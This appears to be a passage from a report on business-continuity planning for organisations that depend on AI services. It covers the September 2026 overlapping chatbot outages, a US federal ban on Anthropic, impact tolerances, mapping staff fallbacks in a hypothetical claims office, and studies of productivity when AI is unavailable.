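Overlapping outages are harder to count. In June 2024 ChatGPT went down for nearly three hours, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems at the same time, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within an hour and a half of one another. Walker wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but losing all three at once is unusual. The times below are in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

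| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None: Google reported no incident |

The start time for Claude's outage is when Anthropic opened its status entry, which Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok's failure the earliest confirmed, but gives an earlier start time for Claude's. A difference of a few minutes means little, because a company opens a status entry when it notices a fault, which may be after the fault begins. The end time for Grok's outage comes from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up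 call*.

Sources disagree most about the timing of the ChatGPT outage. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI said the routing error began at about 14:43 and was fixed at about 15:17, and later recorded another period of errors. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) has an entry running from 14:58 to 16:55. The after-effects lasted longer for some users, who OpenAI warned might have to pair their phones with Codex again. The times for Gemini come from outside monitoring cited in Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

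The faults were broad but partial. Anthropic's affected its website, its coding and office tools, and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. OpenAI listed 15 ChatGPT components. Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*, reported at the time that most Claude models had recovered by 15:49, except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The damage also depended on local time. An office in London that used Claude lost most of its afternoon, while in San Francisco the fault began before half past six in the morning.

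There is a reasonable case that two of the three failures, Claude's and Grok's, shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists a Memphis data centre that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses. The two companies also opened their status entries four minutes apart. But SpaceXAI did not say which partners it meant, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier.

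The evidence for adding ChatGPT is much weaker. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no outage, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Some coverage blamed Azure's East US region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for it that day in Microsoft's incident history. ITPro also reported a theory from users on X that people who lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek thinks something like this is possible, but OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error. In the first day or so after the outages, nobody had shown that a single infrastructure failure took down Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, or that the failures were independent, since a shared dependency might not appear on any public status page.

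In a *common-mode failure*, one cause disables several systems, or affects all users of one system, at the same time. Tauschek gives better-documented examples. In June 2025 a faulty update at Google Cloud caused errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, because one of them kept data on outside storage that went down in the same outage. A customer who had bought from both companies as a precaution could have lost both. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services spread for more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

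Whether a second provider would have helped on a given day depends on how often the two fail together, and the usual way of estimating this is very unreliable here. If claude.ai and ChatGPT failed independently at their published rates, both would be down for 0.006 × 0.0036 of the time, or about three minutes a quarter. On 3 September their status entries overlapped for 78 minutes, which would take seven years to accumulate at that rate. But the same calculation with IsDown's incident hours gives more than five hours of overlap in January alone. Whether the overlap on 3 September was unusual therefore depends on what counts as being down.

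Multiplying also assumes that faults happen at random times, but services may well fail more often when they are busiest, and many of their busy hours coincide. An assessor would learn more by counting how often serious incidents overlapped in two providers' status histories.

### Withdrawal by order

Status pages don't help with withdrawals, and the best recent example of a withdrawal is a government order. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the military insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing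 business with it.

The order told agencies to stop using Anthropic products at once but gave those with existing deployments six months to phase them out, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic the same period to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Six months is therefore the official estimate of how long replacement would take, or at least the longest the government was willing to wait. That period would have ended at the end of August.

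That doesn't show how long replacement took. The dispute also went to court, and The Information has reported on a ruling, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the ban was carried out in full or that every agency had replaced Claude by September. The actual figure would have to come from the agencies, ideally broken down by task.

The tasks varied considerably. FedScoop found that Commerce Department staff used Claude for analytical reports, charts and documentation, while Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. At Customs and Border Protection, Anthropic was one of several vendors behind a tool that summarised documents, so an alternative was presumably available. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Claude was already widely embedded in the military's platforms, which made it harder to replace there. The same deadline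 applied to a laboratory's pilot project and to software that military units relied on. Any organisation that estimates a single figure for "replacing the AI" will miss differences this large.

The order affected only one provider, but it removed that provider from every federal agency at the same time, which makes it a kind of common-mode failure. It also came from outside the customer-supplier relationship, so an agency that had paid its bills and tested the model thoroughly could still have lost it on a Friday evening.

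Withdrawal can also begin with a developer's suppliers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, describes Anthropic's contract for computing capacity. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has other suppliers, so losing this one would more likely make Claude scarce or slow than unavailable. Anthropic's customers would still have to adjust, and they might learn of the loss late.

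### How much disruption is acceptable

Knowing what could happen doesn't settle which failures deserve a full assessment. For that an organisation needs an *impact tolerance*, the longest or deepest disruption to a service that its operator or regulator will accept. The term comes from financial regulation. Shelby sets out what two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, require of firms:

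1. Identify the important business services.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each one, as a maximum duration or extent of disruption.
3. Map the resources on which each service depends.
4. Show that the service can stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

The transitional period for firms to do this ended in 2025. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. According to Shelby, it requires financial firms to manage their information technology risks, test their resilience, report incidents and control risks from outside suppliers.

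Both sets of rules cover a bank's use of AI, and neither puts the main burden on the company that makes the AI. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology. Under the British rules, it is one of the resources the firm must map and test. Regulators can directly supervise only suppliers that have been designated. DORA has an oversight regime for critical technology providers, and a British law of 2023 lets the Treasury designate outside companies whose failure would threaten the financial system. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major AI providers in Britain as something commentators expected. These rules don't apply to a planning office, but it can use the same method.

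Suppose the town council decides it can accept 100 late decisions. People would wait longer for their extensions and loft conversions, but the office could clear the backlog with a few months of overtime. Falling behind by 24 decisions a week, the office would reach that limit a little over four weeks after the AI fails. If the planners have also lost skill and the office falls behind by 30 a week, it would take just over three weeks. If they reorganise quickly and recover 12 of the 24 decisions a week, it would take about eight.

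Each service has its own tolerance, so one office can have several. The same planners might also have to order a stop to dangerous building work. If the AI reads the incoming complaints and flags the urgent ones, the council may tolerate a delay of a few hours at most. An outage that hardly matters for loft conversions could exceed that limit in a morning. Not every tolerance should be a length of time. Shelby argues that firms also need a limit on wrong answers, because a silent failure can go on for months without any downtime.

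The council should set its limits before anyone measures what the office can do without the AI. Otherwise it will be tempted to call whatever the planners manage acceptable. The limits should be based on the harm to the people who depend on the service, which only someone who knows those people can judge. Financial regulators can push back against a firm that sets itself an easy limit, but nobody does this for the planning office unless the council takes on that role.

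Once the limit is set, most scenarios need only a rough estimate. Outages of an hour or a day would cause far fewer than 100 late decisions on ordinary applications. A six-month withdrawal would put the office far over the limit whether the true shortfall is 400 or 700, so it is more useful to ask how soon the office could get another system. Careful measurement matters most for failures that last between about three and eight weeks, where the planners' remaining skill and the speed at which they reorganise decide whether the town stays within its limit.

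## Map what people know and what they leave to the AI

Once an organisation has set its limits, it has to find out which of its work would stop if the AI did, and who could take that work over. It needs a map that lists the tasks behind a service and the people and tools each task relies on. The planning office could make one, but the method is easier to see in an office whose work falls into separate steps. A hypothetical example is an insurer's claims office where 20 full-time staff settle household claims for burst pipes, storm damage and burglary. They spend 40% of their time on intake, which means reading what customers send and entering it in the claims system. They spend 30% on assessment, which means deciding whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay, 20% on letters and 10% on fraud checks. AI does part of the work in all four steps.

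### Three questions for every task

An assessor should start with what the customer receives, a settled claim, and follow a few real claims from the first email to the payment, because interviews alone would miss some of what the AI does. Some steps also need to be split up. Assessing a claim, for example, includes reading the policy, pricing a repair and noticing damage that predates the storm, and someone who reads policies well may be bad at the other two.

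For each task, the assessor then asks:

1. Who can do it without the AI, and when did each of them last do so?
2. Who can check the AI's work?
3. Who knows how the office uses the AI for it?

Doing and checking are separate skills, and when the AI fails silently, the office relies on the people who can check its work. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing. For example, anyone can compare a typed address with the one on the form. A repair estimate is harder to check, because finding out whether £4,300 is right may require pricing the job again.

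The last question covers which product and provider the office uses, what instructions and documents staff give it, and who holds the passwords. Someone who knows this could set up a replacement fairly quickly. If she is on holiday when the provider fails, her colleagues may spend the first week working it out.

### Class the fallback

Each task also needs an entry for its fallback. Shelby sorts a firm's AI dependencies into three classes:

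- Substitutable: the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort.
- Degradable: the service could go back to a reduced version or to a way of working without AI, such as staff or a fixed set of rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- Irreducible: no workable fallback exists, and the service goes when the AI goes.

A class holds only for a particular failure and limit. The planning office reaches its limit of 100 late decisions a little over four weeks after losing the AI, so the AI would be substitutable if a replacement took three weeks to install, but not if it took two months. An office that writes letters with ChatGPT and keeps Claude in reserve has a fallback on most days, but for over an hour on 3 September it would have had neither. The assessor should therefore write the scenario and the number of days a switch would take beside the class,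 since two people can easily disagree about what is "acceptable". Shelby concedes that the scheme is qualitative and suggests a measured score for time and effort as the next improvement.

He sorts dependencies into four tiers by combining these classes with how critical the AI is to an important service. Tier 1 is for critical dependencies with no fallback. For these, the firm should get assurances from the provider, plan its exit, tell the board and try to create a fallback. Tier 2 is for critical dependencies that have a fallback, which the firm should rehearse. Tier 3 is for non-critical dependencies with no fallback, where the danger is that people gradually start using the AI for more important work. Tier 4 covers the rest, which need only ordinary monitoring.

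The most common mistake in this mapping is probably to write "staff will do it by hand" without checking that they can. Shelby argues that human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional" and would class the dependency as irreducible. One of his examples is a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. Another is a customer-service assistant backed by a contact centre big enough to take all the calls. If the firm shrinks the contact centre because the assistant works so well, the dependency moves towards Tier 1 even though the AI hasn't changed.

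### AI that nobody has listed

Firms that have to map their resources often leave AI out, according to Shelby, because it comes in at a finer level of detail than their catalogue of services covers. A supplier adds it to a product the firm already owns, or a project team connects a model to some step in its work without telling whoever keeps the register. The people who assess AI for accuracy and fairness also seldom share a register with the people who plan for disruption, so a system can pass a thorough review and still appear in no continuity plan.

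Staff also bring in AI themselves. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work. One, who had a background in psychology, took notes during diagnostic conversations, put them in order, pasted them into ChatGPT, copied the results into reports and corrected the phrasing. A routine like this can become a fixed part of someone's job without a purchase order or a meeting, and a list of the organisation's software would not include it.

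An assessor can look for such uses by asking each supplier in writing which model its product calls and what the product does when the model doesn't respond. Expense claims may also show AI subscriptions. Staff will often explain what they use if someone asks what they would miss if it were gone tomorrow morning, but only if they trust that an honest answer won't get them into trouble.

Suppose the claims office has listed one AI system, the tool that proposes payments. The assessor follows ten claims and finds three more uses. The supplier of the claims software added AI to the intake screen in a routine update, and the same software now gives each claim a fraud score. Staff also use a chatbot on their own accounts to write letters. The supplier confirms that its software uses a model from the same provider as the payment tool. Intake, assessment and fraud checks therefore all depend on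 one provider. Together they take up 80% of the staff's time, while the office had thought it was using that provider for 30%.

### The claims office's map

The map might look like this. The classes assume that each step loses its usual provider for a month.

| Step and share of staff time | Who can do it without the AI | Who can check the AI's work | Who knows how the office uses the AI | Fallback |
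|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, 40% | All 20, by typing | All 20 | The software supplier | Degradable |
| Assessment, 30% | Five people who assessed claims before the AI came | The same five | Two of the five | Degradable |
| Letters, 20% | Most staff, from old templates | Most staff | Each user, separately | Substitutable |
| Fraud checks, 10% | Nobody, since the investigator retired | Nobody | The software supplier | Irreducible |

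Intake is not substitutable, even though many other models can read a claim form, because the model is built into the supplier's software and only the supplier can change it. Staff can still type in the claims by hand. Letters are the easiest step to restore, since anyone can open another chatbot the same morning. If all frontier models became unavailable, letters would drop to degradable, and staff would go back to the templates if they could find them.

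An old continuity plan lists "manual review" as the fallback for fraud checks. It dates from when the office had an investigator, who knew which builders' invoices to distrust and which questions to ask on the phone. The AI compares every claim with several years of earlier ones, and nobody left in the office can do that or the investigator's job. This gap is easy to overlook because claims would still be paid on time. It hardly matters in a short outage, when the office could hold back suspicious payments or check them once the AI returns. Over six months, people who cheat insurers might well notice that claims weren't being checked for fraud.

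Fraud checks also take the smallest share of staff time, only 10%, because staff look only at the claims that the AI flags. That share is a poor measure of how much the office depends on the AI for these checks. In general, the more of a task an AI has taken over, the smaller the task's share of staff time. The later calculation of the office's loss must therefore use the time each step would take by hand.

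The map can also count the same person as a fallback for two steps. The five experienced assessors are the only fallback for assessment, and they are also the people everyone would ask about a doubtful claim once the fraud scores stopped. Whoever reviews the map should check that the plan for one step does not rely on people needed for another.

### What questionnaires can add

A map of this kind lists who can do what, but it doesn't measure how well people draw on one another or how they divide their work with the AI. Researchers have questionnaires for both.

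Staff who score high on specialisation, credibility and coordination in Lewis's 15-item questionnaire have probably kept a working division of knowledge and would have colleagues to ask without the AI. The score doesn't show who knows about roofs, or whether the colleague everyone trusts on roofs deserves that trust. It may also partly reflect the AI's work. If claims pass smoothly from intake to assessment because the AI fills in the record between them, staff would report good coordination that could disappear without the AI.

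Replacing "team member" with "AI" in Lewis's items would not solve this. In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) adapted the ideas of specialisation and coordination to software developers' work with AI. They left out credibility because they regarded it as a judgement about human teammates, distinct from trust in a machine.

Akgun and Toker built a questionnaire specifically for people's work with generative AI, the TMS-GenAI. (TMS stands for transactive memory system.) In Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, responded to 27 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After the researchers dropped two weak items, the answers fell into six parts:

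| Part | Reliability | What it could tell an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to think | .87 | How highly people rate their own thinking |
| Ability to remember | .90 | How highly people rate their own memory |
| Familiarity with generative AI | .85 | How much practical experience they have built up with it |
| Credibility | .77 | How far they trust it |
| Specialisation and coordination | .71 | How clearly they divide work with it |
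| Collaboration | .73 | How they work with it more generally |

The reliabilities are good enough for comparing groups, but the six parts are not yet stable. Akgun and Toker's first study of the questionnaire, *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* (2026), also found six, but specialisation and coordination were separate parts, and another was called "Generative AI Offloading". That part sounds the closest to exposure, but the later study has no part with that name. In the first study, they described the instrument as still being developed into a validated scale.

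Adding the six parts into a single dependence score would be a mistake, because a high rating does not indicate more dependence on every part. Someone who rates her own memory highly presumably thinks she needs the AI less, yet that rating would raise her total. Even a single part can be ambiguous. Students who divided work with the AI more clearly were slightly more likely to report thinking critically about its output (a correlation of .17), while trust in the AI was almost unrelated to such reports (.03). If staff behave the same way, those with a clear division of labour might lose more in an outage and less in a silent failure. But the students reported their own critical thinking with a yes-or-no answer, so this is weak evidence about who would catch a wrong payment.

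The students answered the questionnaire once, about themselves, and were not tested without the AI, so a score of 4 out of 5 can't be converted into claims per week. Comparing offices in different countries is also risky, because familiarity with AI was more strongly associated with a clear division of labour in the American sample than in the Turkish one. The questionnaire is probably most useful for deciding which teams to test first. Staff should answer it separately for each step, because the same person may rework every letter but accept every fraud score.

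### Is the AI a partner?

The TMS-GenAI questionnaire assumes that an AI can be a partner in transactive memory. If it is only a store of information that people consult, the research on departing colleagues would be a poorer guide to losing the AI.

Akgun and Toker summarise a 2023 study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams that could consult an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that drew on the AI for knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only among the better-performing teams. This fits the idea that an AI can be a partner that adds to a team's transactive memory, although good teams may simply get more out of any source.

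Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025), in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, studied two agents built on a health-coaching platform, in a project that began in 2019. MAX helped to treat asthma in children aged 10 to 15. It handled more than 99% of the conversations with the children, reminded the others involved in their care of what came next, and chose when to send its messages. PEACH coached adults who wanted to change a personality trait, such as conscientiousness. From interviews, documents and study reports, the researchers concluded that people treat an agent as a partner if it is good enough at the task, given the task's difficulty. Otherwise they treat it as an external memory, like a notebook. The researchers chose the platform because it was a promising place to find such partnerships, so their study shows that an AI can be a partner but not how often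 it is one.

The 14 people whom Meske and colleagues interviewed described a more lopsided relationship. They knew roughly what the AI was good at, but it learned about their expertise only within a conversation and started again in the next. They gave the instructions and the AI responded. They trusted it to polish text they had already checked. They distrusted it on facts they did not know, but still consulted it and then verified its answers. The sample is small and consists of regular users, most of them daily.

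The sharpest objection comes from a manuscript attached to Çögenli (2026), *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*. It analyses 843 messages that a founder with no software background exchanged with a chatbot from April to July 2026 while building a mobile app. It argues that specialisation, credibility and coordinated retrieval need a partner that holds its share of the knowledge over time, and the chatbot did not. The founder had to keep a memory document up to date, upload it again in each session and sometimes check whether the chatbot had read it. In 85 messages, the founder or the chatbot was moving knowledge from the conversation into a lasting record or updating one. The chatbot did help with its own limitation by writing a sentence to open the next session, and the founder opened three sessions with it.

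This is a single case, and Çögenli was both the founder and the researcher. He developed the manuscript with Claude as part of an experiment in which he gave Claude and ChatGPT the same messages and developed a separate paper with each. The ChatGPT paper instead emphasizes that much of what mattered to the project, such as buying web addresses and registering a trademark, happened outside the chat, so the AI had no information about it. In both accounts, somebody other than the AI had to keep track of the project.

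On this evidence, the partnership between people and an AI is usually one-sided. People keep track of what the AI knows and stop learning what they expect it to know, but most chat tools keep no lasting record of what their users know. People's reliance on the AI is enough to put them at risk of losing access to that knowledge if it fails.

Whether the AI remembers past conversations affects which knowledge is lost when it fails. The AI holds general knowledge, such as how to word a refusal or what a new ceiling costs. If it forgets each conversation, people and files have to hold the case knowledge, such as the fact that a customer has phoned twice or that a neighbour's roof was repaired last year, and this knowledge survives an outage. A product with lasting memory, or an agent like MAX that follows each patient for weeks, may hold both kinds, in which case an outage removes both. The map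 should therefore record where each case's history is and whether staff can read it without the AI. In the claims office, the history is in the supplier's software, which keeps working when the model behind it fails, but staff may lose access to notes they typed into their own chatbot accounts.

### When people are wrong about who knows what

The map depends on what people believe about their own knowledge and one another's, and using AI can distort both. In eight experiments reported in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Adrian Ward found that people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own ability to think and remember. They also wrongly expected to know more in future without the internet's help. Ward suggests that online search is so quick and smooth that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends.

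Ward's experiments used search engines. An AI that writes the whole answer might make it even harder for people to tell its knowledge from their own, though this is a guess. At the least, an assessor shouldn't rely on people simply saying they can do a task without the AI. It is better to ask when they last handled a claim without it, and better still to test them. Ward's result also raises a problem for the TMS-GenAI questionnaire. Two of its six parts ask people to rate their own thinking and memory, and high ratings may reflect either good memories or a good chatbot.

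In Wegner's theory, people update their idea of what a colleague knows with each exchange, so if staff take their questions to an AI instead, those ideas should gradually go out of date. Annunziata and colleagues raised this worry and tested part of it in a survey of 152 software professionals. Respondents who used AI in a discerning way, knowing which tasks to hand over and where their own expertise was better, reported consulting colleagues more often, not less. Those who consulted colleagues more also reported fewer signs that knowledge was stuck with a few people.

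This is only partly reassuring. Discerning use accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people consulted each other, and the survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show which led to the other. Everyone in the sample used AI for at least about half their work, so there were no light users for comparison. The survey also measured how well people used AI rather than how much, and the worry is mainly about people who use it heavily without much thought.

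Whether people ask the AI or a colleague first may matter as much as how often they ask. One developer described "researching and finding useful tips before asking each other", and the people Meske and colleagues interviewed also often went to the AI before a colleague. If people do this, colleagues mostly hear the questions that the AI could not answer. They might then learn a lot about who is good at hard problems but little about who could still do the routine work, which is what an office needs to know when an outage begins.

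AI also weakens some of the evidence people use to build a directory of who knows what. A colleague who made prompt, correct payments before the AI came probably knew how to assess a claim, but now she may only know how to approve one. The claims office can look for errors in these directories by asking all 20 staff whom they would go to for each step without the AI, and comparing the names with the map.

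Suppose that for assessment, 12 people name one of the five experienced assessors and eight name Daniel, who is quick, friendly and rarely has a payment overturned. Daniel joined after the AI and has never priced a repair himself. For fraud checks, 11 people name the investigator who retired. The five assessors need checking too, and one turns out to have moved to complaints three years ago and not assessed a claim since. The office still has four people to fall back on for assessment, but eight of their colleagues would ask Daniel first.

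## Measure performance when the AI is taken away

The claims office's map lists who should be able to do the work without the AI, but not how much they would get done. The best way to find out is to watch them try. Some researchers use *natural experiments*, in which an outage or a ban takes the AI away at a time no researcher chose. Others arrange planned withdrawals, in which people agree to work without the AI for a set time. An outage can affect millions of people who had no chance to prepare, but researchers can study only what somebody happened to record. Researchers can choose what to measure in a planned withdrawal, but the participants know it is a test.

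### The rate ratio and its comparison group

Most outage studies report a *rate ratio*, which is the amount of work people did during the outage divided by the amount they would have done in the same period without one. The planning office normally decides 12 applications a day. If it decides eight on the day the AI fails, the ratio is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, and the office seems to have lost a third of its output.

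Nobody can observe what the office would have done that day, so the 12 is an estimate. The simplest way to get it is to look at the same people at comparable times, such as the same weekday in earlier weeks. It is better to look also at people who kept their AI. Suppose a neighbouring town, whose system kept working, went from its usual 20 decisions to 18 on the same day because a holiday was coming. Some of the drop then had nothing to do with the AI, and the corrected ratio is

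(8 ÷ 12) ÷ (18 ÷ 20) = 0.74.

The outage reduced the office's output by about a quarter rather than a third. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if output at the two offices would have followed the same trend without the outage. Researchers check this by seeing whether the trends matched in the weeks before.

Which loss a study measures also depends on the comparison it makes. Comparing performance in an outage with performance on normal days with the AI gives the whole loss, A − U. Comparing it with the same people's performance before they had the AI, or with that of people who never had it, shows whether they have fallen below the pre-AI baseline. An office can lose a third of its output in an outage and still produce more than it did before it bought the system.

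### Support agents who kept their speed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. An engineer caused one failure in September 2020 by overloading the system with a test.

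The researchers compared how long chats took during outages with how long they took before the agents had the assistant. After about a month with the assistant, agents were hardly faster during outages than they had been at the start, but after three months they handled chats faster even when it was down. This is the best evidence that people can keep much of a gain from AI when the AI is missing. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, takes this as a sign that the system had taught the agents answers rather than deskilled them.

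The estimates are noisy. Taken literally, they would mean that agents did better without the assistant, since chats were 15 to 25% shorter during outages and only 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. The researchers suspect that outages happened to coincide with different kinds of chat. They also had data on how long each chat took, but not on whether the customer's problem was solved.

How these agents worked matters more. They decided what to send, and on average they followed only about 38% of the suggestions. Even when the assistant was working, it offered nothing in 30 to 40% of chats, so the agents still regularly worked unaided. Those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages, while those who mostly ignored them showed no improvement. An assessor should therefore ask whether staff see the AI's reasoning and act on it themselves. The letter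 writers in the claims office, who rework drafts, look rather like the support agents. Someone who approves a payment that the AI has already calculated gets much less practice.

### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges record trades to the millisecond, so their data quickly show when investors change what they do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the researchers found eight large outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and checked the news to make sure that no other service had failed at the same time. Trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages.

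The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes after ChatGPT went down. It was larger for companies that had released news that day, and larger among institutions than among small investors. This pattern suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of news, not to place orders. Because of the delay, a researcher who looked only at the first 20 minutes of each outage would have concluded that nobody depended on ChatGPT.

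*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied small investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, small investors traded 5.6% less by volume and made 6.3% fewer trades, but prices swung less and trading became slightly cheaper. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had been leading many small investors to overreact in the same direction at once.

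Other evidence points towards a real loss. Cheng and colleagues found signs of less informed trading during outages, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices adjusted to new information more slowly. Trading fell in both studies that measured it, but that alone doesn't show anyone was worse off. An organisation that counts letters sent or documents opened can likewise mistake a drop in activity for a loss, since the AI may have generated some that nobody needed.

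### New software stops, running software carries on

*AIDA* (Wu, November 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 AI incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The registry is more useful than a raw list of status reports because Wu merged duplicates. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage in July 2026.

Wu then looked for the effects on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when someone releases a new program and every trade that the program makes. The 8,997 operators in the main sample run programs that profit from price differences between exchanges, from the order in which trades go through, and from loans that fall due for forced repayment. Wu's model explains the number of operators who release new trading software on a day by the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on that day and on each of the three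 days before, allowing for weekday and month:

expected releases on day *t* = exp(α + β₀*H*ₜ + β₁*H*ₜ₋₁ + β₂*H*ₜ₋₂ + β₃*H*ₜ₋₃ + weekday + month).

*H* is the number of hours of disruption. The rate ratio for an eight-hour disruption is exp(8β₀) on the same day, exp(8β₁) on the next day, and so on.

| | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
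| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu attributes the second dip to the days it takes to write and test software. An outage delays programs that were nearly finished, as well as those that would have been ready two days later.

Over the first three days, the operators missed about 0.85 of a normal day's releases (0.33 + 0.18 + 0.34). On the fourth, releases rose above normal, but the extra 0.23 made up only about a quarter of the shortfall. Wu estimates that total releases over the four days were 15% below normal, with an interval from almost no loss to 31%. The model stops there, so the remaining releases may have come later or not at all.

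Two checks make the loss of the AI a more likely cause than a general disruption. The same operators released other kinds of program at nearly their usual rate (0.94), and the main ratio was 0.66 after adjusting for simultaneous cloud failures. Results from a second blockchain, Base, are weaker. Releases there fell by some measures, but one hourly count of new trading programs didn't change.

Trading programs that were already running kept working during outages. Arbitrage, which profits from price differences, continued at 99% of its usual rate. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, so waiting for a language model's response would make a trade too late. The operators depended on AI to build their software but not to run it. An organisation whose AI writes its software might therefore not notice an outage for days, while falling behind on every repair and new feature.

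One kind of trade, forced loan repayments, did fall during outages, but the size of the drop depended on the comparison. Wu found that these repayments ran at 0.51 of their usual rate compared with nearby days, and at 0.24 compared with the same weekday in earlier weeks. The two comparisons cover partly different outages. Forced repayments also come in bursts when prices move, so a few busy comparison days can make an ordinary day look like a steep drop. Wu leaves the result unresolved.

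The model also assumes that each extra hour of disruption cuts releases by the same proportion. This gives a ratio of about 0.82 for a four-hour disruption, which seems reasonable. For a full working week it gives 0.67⁵, or 0.14, but Wu studied no disruption longer than a day, and operators with a week to adapt would surely find another provider.

### Italy's ban in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and Italian users had no official access for four weeks. Several researchers used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries.

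Within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. Their other activity didn't change significantly, nor did any activity among programmers who listed no organisation.

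The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no overall effect on output and a small improvement among less experienced programmers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a loss, concentrated among the least experienced.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
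|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four weeks of ban, four weeks after |
| Main outcome | Whether a person produced anything on a given day | How many projects, code changes and proposed changes a person made in a week |
| All programmers | No significant change | 6.4% less |
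| Less experienced | 8% more likely to produce something (accounts opened since 2017) | 15.2% less (newest quarter of accounts) |
| More experienced | No significant change in output, but fewer reported problems closed | No significant change |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to time. Programming goes in cycles of design, coding and testing, so four days may be too short to show a loss. But their weekly estimates don't support this. The ratio was 0.921 in the first week of the ban, 0.971 in the second, 0.993 in the third and 0.926 in the fourth. Only the first week, which is the one Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, was clearly below 1.

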